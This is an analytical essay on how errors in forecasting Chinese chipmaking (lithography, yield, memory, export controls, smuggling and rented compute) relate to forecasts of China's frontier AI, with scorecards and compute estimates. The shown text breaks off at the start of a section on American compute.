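# What Errors in Forecasting Chinese Chips Imply for Forecasting China's Frontier AI

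## What has to be forecast between a chip factory and an AI model?

The most capable AI models are trained in data centers filled with AI chips, which are processors built for training and running such models. Examples include the GPUs of the American company Nvidia and the Ascend line of China's Huawei. Very few factories can make these chips. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the best of them and to the machines that make them. China has put large sums into indigenization, which means replacing imported technology with technology designed and made at home. Governments, investors and people who study the risks of AI want to know how far this effort will get and what it will mean for Chinese AI.

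Forecasters have repeatedly misjudged Chinese chipmaking, sometimes expecting too little of it and sometimes too much. Those errors do not necessarily carry over to forecasts of Chinese AI models. Half a dozen steps lie between the factory and the model, each with its own bottleneck, and a forecast about one step can be wrong while a forecast about the next is still right.

### From lithography machine to finished chip

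Chipmaking starts with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon usually 300 millimeters across. A lithography machine shines light through a patterned mask to print circuits on it, layer after layer. The industry sorts its factories by process node, a generation of manufacturing named in nanometers (7 nm, 5 nm). A smaller number means a more advanced generation, but it no longer measures any particular part of the chip.

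Shorter wavelengths of light can print finer patterns on a chip. The most advanced machines of the older type, deep ultraviolet (DUV), use 193 nm light, while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm light. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes EUV machines, and export controls cover them (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). A factory without EUV can still reach 7 nm by exposing the same layer several times with DUV, but each extra exposure takes time, costs money and adds a chance of misalignment.

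Misaligned layers produce defective chips, so the next quantity to forecast is yield, the share of dies (the individual chips cut from a wafer) that work. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, an analysis for the research organization Epoch AI, Blablová and Rahman (2025) gave reported 7 nm yields of under 50% for SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, and 90% for Taiwan's TSMC. On a wafer with room for 80 dies, that is fewer than 40 working dies for SMIC and 72 for TSMC. A forecaster who correctly predicted the month of China's first 7 nm chip could still be wrong by nearly a factor of two about how many working chips a given number of wafers would produce.

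A working die is not yet an AI chip. A packaging plant has to mount it next to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips with a very wide connection to the processor, because a processor that performs hundreds of trillions of operations a second would otherwise sit waiting for data. Packaging and memory are scarce everywhere, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), and US controls restrict China's purchases of HBM as well. This changes the arithmetic. Wafers, dies per wafer and yield multiply together, but dies and memory combine as a minimum:

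finished chips = the smaller of (wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip) and (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

If, hypothetically, China has dies for 800,000 chips but memory for only 300,000, a forecaster who expected dies for 400,000 is wrong by a factor of two. That error doesn't change the forecast of finished chips, because memory limits output to 300,000 either way.

In 2022 the Chinese designer Biren presented the BR100, a processor with a rated speed of 1,024 trillion operations a second, slightly above the 989 trillion of Nvidia's H100 from the same year. Anyone who had forecast that no Chinese design would match Nvidia that soon was wrong. But Biren relied on TSMC to make the chip, export restrictions cut off the wafers, and, as Blablová and Rahman record, the BR100 never went into large-scale production. The mistake about design would therefore have caused almost no error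 in a forecast of China's computing power.

### From chips to a released model

Training a large model takes thousands of chips connected by fast links in a cluster. The cluster supplies compute, the computing power available or used for AI, which analysts measure in operations or in equivalents of a standard chip. Ansari gives the usual reasons why governments try to control compute rather than data or algorithms: large training runs need visible facilities that use a lot of power, sellers can refuse to supply advanced chips, and operations can be counted.

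Chip counts are hard to compare because Chinese chips differ from Nvidia's in speed, memory bandwidth, networking and software. In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that China was "right behind us", but he did not say by what measure. According to Blablová and Rahman's figures from July of that year, Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, had a third of the rated speed of Nvidia's B200 and 40% of its memory bandwidth. Huawei's network for connecting its chips ran at less than half the speed of Nvidia's. Rated speed also overstates the performance users get. In tests by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, the 910C reached about 60% of the performance of the H100, an older Nvidia chip, although the specifications alone would suggest about three quarters. Software is part of the reason. Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, is twelve years older than Huawei's equivalent, which developers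 describe as unstable and poorly documented.

Developers then divide their compute among experiments, training the final model, and inference (running the finished model for users). This split matters for forecasting because the chips are not interchangeable in practice. Many Chinese teams run inference on Huawei chips and save their Nvidia chips for large training runs. If Huawei makes twice as many chips as expected, the extra chips should first increase the number of users a company can serve, and they would help training only to the extent that they free Nvidia chips for it. Blablová and Rahman calculated that the Ascend chips Huawei hoped to make in 2025 could in theory perform about 10<sup>28</sup> operations in a year. They still judged that these chips would probably not be enough to create leading models, because dozens of developers would share them, much of the work would be inference,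 and large Huawei clusters had used their chips inefficiently.

The chain ends with a released model. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that the developer publishes the trained parameters and anyone with enough hardware can run the model. Forecasters measure models by benchmark scores or by the lag, which is how long ago the US frontier reached the capability that the best Chinese model has now. Compute affects both measures, but so do better training methods and distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's outputs.

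A country can have far less compute than its rival and still be only a short time behind in AI capability. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a 2026 study by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows the Chinese economy, describes China's total data-center computing power as substantially lower than that of the US industry, and reports that leading Chinese developers name compute as a core constraint. It also predicts that China will match Mythos, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking skills, "within months". Converting a compute deficit into a time gap requires a theory of how compute produces capability.

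| Link | What a forecaster has to predict | Unit | Outside supply that can enter here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography and process | When a Chinese factory first makes a chip at a given node | Date | Imported machines |
| Wafers and yield | How many working dies come out | Dies a year | Dies made abroad |
| Packaging and memory | How many complete AI chips come out | Chips a year | Imported memory |
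| Clusters | How much computing power developers can use | Operations, or equivalents of a standard chip | Older stocks, licensed imports, smuggled chips, rented data centers |
| Use of compute | How large the biggest training run is | Operations per run | Rented data centers |
| Released model | How capable the best model is | Benchmark score | Distillation |
| Comparison with the US | How far behind that model is | Months of lag | |

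### The export controls

The US Commerce Department's first broad rule, of October 7, 2022, restricted exports to China of advanced computing chips and chipmaking equipment, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened it a year later. Nvidia sold China weaker chips, the H800 and then the H20, designed to fall below the legal thresholds. The US government froze H20 sales in April 2025 and lifted the freeze in July. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a stronger chip, to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on January 15. Officials now review applications for chips up to about the H200's level case by case instead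 of presuming refusal, and shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what its maker ships to American users. Officials still presume refusal for stronger chips, including Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), dated May 31, confirmed that advanced chips for companies with Chinese headquarters need a license wherever the chips go. The newest rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a license for chips bound for any data center worldwide that the exporter knows will provide significant compute to Chinese-headquartered companies. The rule also adds license requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

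### Ways around the chain

Chinese AI developers have never had to wait for Chinese factories to make their chips. Before the US export controls, Nvidia held about 90% of the Chinese market for AI chips, and a chip bought in 2021 keeps working whatever export rules the US later adopts. Blablová and Rahman found that more than 90% of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 were trained on Western hardware. The first model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese hardware came from the company iFlytek in January 2024. For most of the years in which analysts were misjudging SMIC, its output therefore had little to do with how good Chinese models were. Errors in forecasting that output had almost no physical way to carry over to forecasts of the models, which makes the chip record hard to use as evidence about models.

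Licensed imports also pass through several steps, and the H200 shows that approval at one step may not lead to delivery. The US approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but in July 2026 a US commerce official said that only a "very small quantity" had reached the mainland and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The chips also needed import licenses from Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) described the first deliveries in August and reported that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (The Express Tribune, 2026). About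 600,000 more were in Hong Kong without Beijing's approval, and Nvidia had stopped shipping.

A forecaster who predicted the American policy change would therefore have been right about the law, but wrong by a factor of about ten if they had assumed that all the chips allowed under it were in mainland data centers. The number of H200s that reached China in 2026 also depends on what counts as reaching China. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the chips in storage there have legally arrived, even though they aren't being used to train models.

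Smuggled chips are harder to count. On December 3, 2026, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Ansari points out that the controls include no technical means of checking where a chip is or who uses it after the sale.

Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad without bringing them across the border. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how Megaspeed, a Singapore company, filled data centers across Southeast Asia with Nvidia chips and sold the computing time to Chinese technology giants. A forecast of chips inside China would miss this compute, although it can train Chinese models as well as domestic compute can. The November rule aims to stop these rentals. Its threshold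 for "significant" compute is equivalent to roughly 760 chips of the H100's speed, far fewer than in a frontier cluster, and Morrison Foerster notes that data centers already serving Chinese customers above that level have 90 days to obtain a license. How much compute Chinese companies can still rent in 2027 depends on licensing decisions and enforcement, which no model of chip factories can predict.

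Foreign supply can also enter in the middle of the chain, where it is easy to mistake for domestic progress. Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate that TSMC made more than two million dies for Huawei's Ascend 910B and shipped them to shell companies after the controls came in. An analyst who credited the resulting chips to SMIC would have overestimated Chinese manufacturing but got Huawei's chip supply about right.

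### Which errors travel

When a forecast multiplies several estimates together, their errors multiply too. Suppose a forecaster calculates usable compute from wafer output, yield, speed per chip and the share of time the chips spend on useful work, and each estimate is off by a factor of 1.5. If all four are too high or all four are too low, the result is off by a factor of about five. If two are too high and two are too low, the errors cancel, so scoring only the final compute forecast can hide four bad estimates.

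Elsewhere in the chain, an error in forecasting chip output has no effect on the model forecast if another input is the bottleneck, as when there is no memory to go with the dies. The effect is smaller if developers can substitute, for example by renting computing power in Malaysia when they cannot buy chips from Huawei. These conditions change, and Rhodium Group argues that the substitutes are vulnerable to further US restrictions and that China's ability to compete on compute will ultimately depend on its own supply chain. If Rhodium is right, errors in forecasting Chinese chip output will matter more for forecasts of Chinese models in the late 2020s than they did in the early 2020s.

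Errors in chip forecasts may also recur in model forecasts because the same person brings one mistaken belief to both. Someone who overrates how strictly officials enforce export controls will tend to underestimate Chinese chip output, smuggled and rented compute, and the models trained on both. Someone who takes company announcements at face value will tend to overestimate them. The chip record would then be informative about model forecasts even if none of the misjudged chips had ever trained a model. How much a forecaster of Chinese AI should learn from the history of Chinese chips depends on which errors carry over to model forecasts, and whether they do so through the hardware or through the forecaster's assumptions.

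## In which direction have forecasts of Chinese chips been wrong?

People who follow the chip industry often say that outsiders always underestimate China. When a Shanghai company began making China's first advanced lithography machines in July 2026, ChinaTechNews's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) presented the news as an embarrassment for analysts who had dismissed the country's ambitions. It was referring to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had published with The Substrate a month earlier.

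Analysts have underestimated what Chinese factories could do with imported machines, but their forecasts of China's own lithography machines have so far been about right or too optimistic. The record therefore doesn't justify moving every forecast date earlier, as it would if outsiders always underestimated China.

### The 14 nm ceiling

The US rule of October 2022 restricted chipmaking equipment for Chinese factories working at 14 or 16 nm and below, and many observers expected SMIC to stall around those nodes. In August 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a processor that SMIC had made at 7 nm. These observers had underestimated SMIC by two process nodes. Some evidence against their forecast was public before the rule came out. In July 2022 the chip-analysis firm TechInsights had found a SMIC 7 nm chip in a Bitcoin-mining machine.

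Nothing in physics put the limit at 14 nm. The finest pattern that a lithography machine can print in one exposure follows from a short formula:

half-pitch = k<sub>1</sub> × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and k<sub>1</sub>, which covers everything else about the process, has a physical minimum of 0.25. The best DUV machines are immersion machines, which put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to raise the numerical aperture to 1.35. With 193 nm light, they can print a half-pitch as small as about 36 nm.

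To make finer lines, factories use self-aligned quadruple patterning. They coat the sides of each printed line, then remove the line and keep the coatings, which leaves two thin lines. Then they repeat the process. The research firm SemiAnalysis calculated that this method can make even the closest wires in TSMC's 5 nm process, which repeat every 28 nm. Their half-pitch is 14 nm, so the machine has to print a half-pitch of only four times that, or 56 nm, which requires a k<sub>1</sub> of 0.39.

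SMIC's progress therefore depended on having immersion machines, which it had. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, by the AI Futures Project's count. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* concludes that the countrywide controls kept out only the most advanced equipment. Forecasters who believed in the ceiling had mainly overestimated the controls. Their error had little to do with indigenization, because SMIC made Huawei's chip on foreign machines. Although the phone was good evidence of SMIC's skill, it gave little indication of how soon China could do without ASML.

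A persistence forecast, which simply assumes that a quantity will stay as it has been, would have done better. *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?* (2024), from the Washington think tank ITIF, quotes G. Dan Hutcheson of TechInsights, who reckoned that Chinese companies were two generations behind, as they had been five and ten years earlier. Assuming the same gap in 2023, when TSMC was making 3 nm chips, would have pointed to 7 nm for China. The gap has since grown to three generations. By June 2026 TSMC was producing at 2 nm, while SMIC had apparently not reached a viable yield at 5 nm. Anyone who took the phone as a sign that China would keep closing the gap has been too optimistic for three years.

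### Targets and market forecasts

Made in China 2025, Beijing's industrial plan of 2015, called for making 70% of the country's chips at home by 2025. Market analysts expected far less. In January 2021, the research firm IC Insights forecast that the share would rise from about 16% in 2020 to 19% in 2025. By TechInsights' count, it was already around 23% in 2023. The analysts' forecast was therefore a few points too low, while the target was roughly forty points too high.

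These percentages include all chips made in China, including those from factories owned by South Korean or Taiwanese companies. IC Insights estimated that companies headquartered in China supplied only about 6% of the Chinese market in 2020. A forecaster who doesn't specify which share they mean can be off by a factor of almost three, even if they are right about the industry.

The plan also set equipment targets, which CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* lists. Chinese companies were to supply half of the lithography machines for 90 nm chips before 2020, make immersion DUV machines before 2025 and make EUV machines before 2030. They missed the first target almost completely. They missed the second by about a year and a half, if the machines of July 2026 count. Officials set such goals partly to mobilize money and effort, so missing them is not very surprising, but a forecaster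 who treated them as predictions would have been far too optimistic.

Khan and Flynn (2020) wrote that China made about 2% of the world's chipmaking equipment and could not replace essential imports if the United States and its allies cut them off. That has held for lithography, but it was too pessimistic about the machines that etch wafers or deposit thin films on them, which James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, finds Chinese suppliers selling well. The memory maker YMTC bought roughly half its equipment from American suppliers before the US restricted it in 2022, and it is now moving toward factories with mostly Chinese tools, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). Making forecasts more optimistic for all Chinese chip equipment would have improved those for etching but worsened those for lithography.

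### Machines that never reached a production line

Many of the hopes came from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), for years the leading Chinese lithography company. It started in 2002 with a state contract to develop a DUV machine but fell well short, so the government had to launch a second program in 2008. According to the AI Futures Project, SMEE earned about $50 million from an early type of DUV machine with 248 nm light, then discontinued it for lack of interest. It had a 90 nm prototype in 2011 but has never sold that machine commercially. In December 2023 a shareholder announced online that SMEE had achieved a 28 nm machine, but the post quickly disappeared. Two years later a government contract for a machine with "800" in its model number revived the rumor, although the machine was probably a simpler one.

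Chinese chipmakers didn't want such equipment. One Chinese executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that it was "only theoretically usable" and that no chipmaker had dared to switch it on in a factory. Chipmakers were reluctant because those that can buy from ASML lose yield and speed by using a worse machine. But a toolmaker needs data from thousands of real wafers to find and fix its machine's faults, so a machine that nobody uses doesn't get better.

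Demonstrating a lithography machine is weak evidence that it can make chips in volume. A prototype only has to print a fine pattern once, while a production machine has to expose well over a hundred wafers an hour, align every layer with the one below and keep running. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, a review of Chinese lithography claims, stresses that precision is not enough without throughput. ASML shipped its first EUV demonstration machines in 2006, 14 years before TSMC began commercial 5 nm production with EUV.

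Forecasters who kept to this distinction did well. In 2022 a public forecasting platform asked whether SMEE would list a new lithography machine on its website that year. The 60 forecasters' final estimate was 3% (RAND Forecasting Initiative, *Will the Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment Co. list a new lithography machine*, 2022), and SMEE listed no new machine.

### Base rates from ASML's history

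The AI Futures Project forecasts when two kinds of Chinese chipmaking machines will reach large-scale commercial use: immersion DUV machines that can make 7 nm chips, and EUV machines that can make 5 nm chips or better. The forecast starts from base rates, which are estimates based on how long similar things took in the past. There are few similar cases besides ASML, which had 98.7% of the immersion market in 2024 and all of the EUV market.

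The industry-level method takes the time the global industry needed to get from the start of development to commercial use, and adds it to the year China started. The product-level method identifies the old ASML machine that the best Chinese machine resembles, and adds the time ASML and its customers needed from there. The AI Futures Project applies each method twice, once for an earlier plausible result and once for a later one.

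| Milestone | Method | Period in the industry's history | Chinese starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm immersion DUV | Industry | First DUV research machine (1988) to TSMC's 7 nm production (2018): 30 years | SMEE's founding, 2002 | 2032 |
| | Industry | ASML's first DUV machine (1991) to 2018: 27 years | SMEE's first comparable machine, 2011 | 2038 |
| | Product | ASML's machines of 2007 to its first 7 nm-capable one (2015): 8 years | Prototype in testing, 2025 | 2033 |
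| | Product | 2007 to TSMC's 7 nm production (2018): 11 years | Same prototype | 2036 |
| 5 nm EUV | Industry | First commercial consortium (1997) to TSMC's 5 nm production (2020): 23 years | Made in China 2025, 2015 | 2038 |
| | Industry | Same 23 years | Start of serious commercial effort, 2021 | 2044 |
| | Product | Demonstration machine of 2008 to 2020: 12 years | EUV prototype, 2025 | 2037 |
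| | Product | Demonstration machine of 2006 to 2020: 14 years | Same prototype | 2039 |

The midpoints for DUV are 2035 by the first method and between 2034 and 2035 by the second. For EUV they are 2041 and 2038. The close match for DUV is weak evidence that the dates are right, because both methods use the same company's history and mostly the same end date. The ranges reflect only the AI Futures Project's changes to a few start and end dates, so the real uncertainty is wider. If the Chinese effort is counted from the second state program in 2008 instead of SMEE's founding, the earliest industry-level date for DUV moves from 2032 to 2038. CSET's *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* describes EUV as a 30-year race, and 30 years from 2015 would be 2045.

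For DUV, the fairer end point is 2015, when ASML had a capable machine, rather than 2018, when TSMC started 7 nm production. TSMC needed a whole new manufacturing process as well as the lithography machine. SMIC already runs a 7 nm process on ASML machines. Fitting a Chinese machine into that process is hard, but SMIC doesn't have to invent the rest.

The AI Futures Project gives many more reasons to adjust but does not quantify them. Chinese engineers know which approaches worked for ASML, so they can skip xenon, which ASML tried as the fuel for its EUV light source before settling on tin. They can also hire former ASML staff, take apart old machines, buy parts secondhand and draw on a state fund that plans to invest $48 billion across the chip industry. AI may speed up the software and simulation work. But China has no equivalent of Zeiss, the German company that makes ASML's optics, and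 its suppliers have under 1% of the market for the light-sensitive coatings that DUV lithography needs. SMIC is also a less experienced partner than TSMC was for ASML. Most of the advantages shorten the search for a design that works, but the milestones measure the later work of making it reliable, which the handicaps slow.

Some forecasts that sound much faster may be consistent with slower ones. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully indigenous DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. ASML's EUV machines were arguably pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019, so Patel could be right about 2030 and China could still not reach high-volume production until the 2040s. The same applies to the Chinese government's goal of getting working chips from its EUV prototype by 2028, or by 2030 according to people close to the project cited in a Reuters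 report reposted on SemiWiki. In The Star's *China's EUV goals not likely this decade* (2026), Ahn Jin-ho, a materials scientist at Hanyang University in Seoul, made the same distinction, calling a one-off demonstration possible but a machine for high-volume manufacturing unlikely within ten years.

### The machines of July 2026

On July 27 The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* broke the news, and ASML's shares fell by about 8%. Two days later Reuters named the manufacturer as Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company that had absorbed teams from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, the Huawei-linked firm behind the 2025 prototype. According to the Reuters report, carried in The Straits Times as *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), the plan was for about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in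 2027, for SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) has since reported that the first five were delivered by the end of July. In September the Financial Times reported a target of 12 machines from Yuliangsheng by the end of the year, as relayed in TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China's DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026). Aishengna and Yuliangsheng share an address, so these may well be the same machines.

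None of this refutes a forecast of the mid-2030s, because that forecast concerns 7 nm chips in commercial volume. The new machines are 28 nm class, and chipmakers are trying them out on simpler chips while engineers refine them. They also still contain foreign parts, including some critical components from Japan. The Financial Times reported that Yuliangsheng uses Zeiss lenses, possibly bought secondhand, since Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. Five machines a year is far below ASML's roughly 130. Even if China builds all 25 planned for 2026 and 2027, they would equal about a seventh of the DUV machines it imported between 2021 and 2024. The day after the news, JP Morgan analysts told investors that a handful of tools is a long way from high-volume manufacturing, which depends on yield and reliability over thousands of wafers.

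Still, it is reasonable to move the forecast one year earlier in response to the news. The AI Futures Project had expected a machine like this in 2027 and thought it would resemble the NXT:1950i, which ASML shipped in 2009. If the 2026 machines are that good, China is a year ahead of the product-level schedule. ASML reached a 7 nm-capable machine six years after the NXT:1950i, and TSMC first used one in production after nine, so the forecast range for China moves from 2033–2036 to 2032–2035. The AI Futures Project also advised readers to ignore announcements and watch whether chipmakers use domestic machines on real wafers, and SMIC's tests are at least an early step toward that.

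In September the bank UBS estimated that China could produce immersion DUV machines in high volume within two to five years but was unlikely to develop EUV within a decade. The EUV estimate agrees with the base rates, whose earliest date is 2037. The DUV estimate, 2028 to 2031, looks faster than the base rates. Yet UBS also put China's capabilities about where ASML's were in 2004. Starting from that comparison, the product-level method gives 2037 for 7 nm-capable machines and 2040 for commercial 7 nm production. UBS's DUV estimate is consistent with its 2004 comparison if "high volume" means many immersion machines of any type, or if UBS expects China to move much faster than ASML did. If a Chinese factory produced a hundred 28 nm-class machines in 2030, UBS's DUV forecast would be right, but the AI Futures Project's forecast would remain unresolved.

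### An expert panel and a crowd

In October 2024 RAND, the American research institute, asked a forecasting crowd how likely it was that a Chinese organization would produce immersion DUV machines before January 1, 2026. The machines had to process at least 140 wafers an hour, about half the speed of one of ASML's best models, and prototypes and research machines did not count. The crowd's final forecast was 37% (RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce DUV (ArFi) photolithography machines* (2024)). The same crowd gave a 45% chance that a Chinese organization would produce EUV machines before 2030 that could process at least 90 wafers an hour (RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce EUV photolithography machines* (2024)).

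At the end of 2025 SMIC was still testing a prototype, so the answer to the first question was almost certainly no. Forecasts like this are often graded with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (0 for no, 1 for yes), so lower is better. The crowd's 37% scores 0.37² = 0.14, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50% and 0.01 for a forecast of 10%. The crowd correctly thought that no was more likely, but it still overestimated China's chances. Its 45% for EUV looks even more optimistic, because the base rates give 2037 as the earliest date. RAND had told the participants that it would not score these questions, which may have made them less careful.

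RAND's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* (May 2026) then compared the crowd with a panel of experts who used the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see one another's reasoning and revise. According to ThinkTankWeekly's summary (2026), both groups named similar factors, but the experts were slightly more accurate and put more weight on how little time China had. The 2030 deadline was still ahead, so only one of the two questions had an outcome, which isn't enough to show that panels beat crowds. The experts' emphasis on time matches the lesson of the base rates, and a crowd that sees China's money, talent and political will can easily overlook the years of testing that remain.

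### The scorecard, and what it leaves out

| Subject | Forecast or target | Outcome by late 2026 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process node | Controls hold SMIC near 14 nm (2022) | 7 nm phone chip in 2023 | Too low |
| Process node | SMIC stays two generations behind (persistence) | Two behind in 2023, three in 2026 | About right, lately too high |
| Chips made in China | 70% of the market by 2025 (official target) | About 23% in 2023 | Far too high |
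| Chips made in China | 19% by 2025 (IC Insights, 2021) | About 23% in 2023 | Slightly too low |
| Equipment | China cannot replace controlled imports (Khan and Flynn, 2020) | True of lithography, less so of etching and deposition | Right for lithography, too low elsewhere |
| Lithography | Half of 90 nm machines Chinese before 2020 (official target) | No commercial sales of SMEE's 90 nm machine | Far too high |
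| Lithography | Immersion DUV production before 2025 (official target) | Began in 2026 | Too high |
| Lithography | 3% chance of a new SMEE product in 2022 (crowd) | No new product | About right |
| Lithography | 37% chance of high-volume immersion DUV before 2026 (crowd, 2024) | Only prototypes | Too high |
| Lithography | 7 nm DUV in 2032–2038, EUV in 2037–2044 (AI Futures Project, 2026) | 28 nm-class machines in testing, EUV prototype with no chips | Open |
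| Lithography | 45% chance of high-volume EUV before 2030 (crowd, 2024) | Prototype with no chips | Open |

Excluding official targets, slightly more forecasts were too low than too high. With so few entries, the subject of each error matters more than the count. The clear underestimates were about what China could do with foreign machines, or about equipment that is easier to copy than a lithography machine. No settled forecast about lithography in the table was too low. Huawei's output of AI chips depends on progress in lithography as well as in these other areas, so neither pattern applies to it directly.

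The table is also not a fair sample, because any list of well-known forecasts will overrepresent underestimates. When Huawei releases a phone, journalists look up who had called it impossible, and the story lasts for years. Overestimates get less attention because a deadline passes and there is no event to report. SMEE's 28 nm machine is still missing, but there was no particular day when its absence became news. Hardly anyone remembers that 60 people correctly gave SMEE's next product a 3% chance.

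Timing adds a second distortion, which would remain even if people had perfect memories. Suppose that one analyst says in 2026 that China will have high-volume EUV by 2035, and another says that it won't. If China succeeds in 2031, we will know then that the first was right and the second wrong. If China fails, we won't know until 2035. Before the deadline, the only settled cases are those in which China succeeded early, so a reviewer who leaves out the open forecasts will find that skeptics do badly, even if most of them turn out to be right.

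The best protection is a list of questions written down, with dates and criteria, before the answers were known. The RAND Forecasting Initiative has closed, but its archive keeps such questions whether or not the results made news. The AI Futures Project's forecast for DUV could still be proved wrong in any year before 2032, but it can't be confirmed until then.

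## How much AI compute does China have, and how well was it forecast?

Chinese lithography machines have so far added almost nothing to China's AI computing power. Nobody publishes a reliable total of the compute that Chinese developers can use, but the best public estimate is about 2.8 million H100-equivalents around the end of 2025, including roughly a million rented abroad. American companies owned at least 14 million.

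An H100-equivalent (H100e) is the rated speed of one Nvidia H100. Analysts usually convert a quantity of some other chip to H100e by dividing that chip's rated speed in 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips.

### Four sources of compute

The estimate of 2.8 million comes from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which adds up the chips China obtained through each channel.

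| Source | Estimate (H100e) | 90% range | Largest uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | Speed and number of Huawei's chips |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Sales of Nvidia's A100 before October 2022 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | Undetected smuggling |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | Undisclosed cloud contracts |
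| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

Legal imports are the easiest to count, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies that report their sales. Huawei chips account for about 700,000 H100e of the domestic total, and nine smaller designers supply the rest.

Smuggling leaves less evidence. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates smuggled compute at 660,000 H100e through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two methods. The first, which gives a median of 530,000, starts from the almost 300,000 H100e that indictments and press investigations allege were diverted, and scales this up to account for undetected smuggling. Two cases, involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the cloud company Megaspeed, make up nearly nine tenths of the alleged total. The second method, which gives a median of 700,000, multiplies the number of gray-market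 sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. The first method depends heavily on a guess about how much smuggling is detected. Detection rates of 10% and 80%, the ends of Epoch's range, imply totals that differ by a factor of eight. New evidence can also change these estimates. The Supermicro indictment alone raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

Rented compute is even harder to estimate. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, put it between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The lower figure is the sum of reported deals, and the upper is roughly all the cloud capacity not taken by American AI labs, so King thinks the true number is probably near the lower end. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion contract that gives Tencent access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Japan, equivalent to 37,500 H100s at about 2.5 H100e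 per chip. The contract was legal when Tencent signed it, but the November 2026 rule on remote access could restrict similar deals.

Carnegie reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest models in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese companies could use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data between China and a distant data center. That objection is weak, because the fast links that training needs are between chips in the same building.

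A companion ChinaTalk article provides a check on the total by working backward from how much Chinese companies and consumers use AI. Running models for users requires an estimated 237,000 H100e in constant operation. If 55% of installed chips are busy at any moment, serving users takes 431,000 H100e of installed chips, and training takes another 128,000. Dividing the sum by 20%, the assumed share of all Chinese AI chips in use at a given time, gives 2.8 million H100e, which matches the earlier total.

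The match is less impressive than it looks, because ChinaTalk considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible for the last step, which gives a range of 1.9 to 5.6 million. The calculation also seems to account for idle chips twice, first with the 55% and then with the 20%. Dividing only the compute in operation by 20% would give about 1.4 million.

Official Chinese figures measure processing speed instead of counting chips. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites a government-backed industry conference that reported 788 exaflops by June 2025, or 788 billion billion 16-bit operations per second. This equals about 800,000 H100e. The market research firm IDC expected 1,037 exaflops by the end of that year. A reader of the first ChinaTalk article pointed to a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration that gave 1,590 exaflops. If the speech used the same measure, IDC's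 forecast was about a third too low and China had 1.6 million H100e, not far from the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk's estimates imply for chips inside the country.

### The American total

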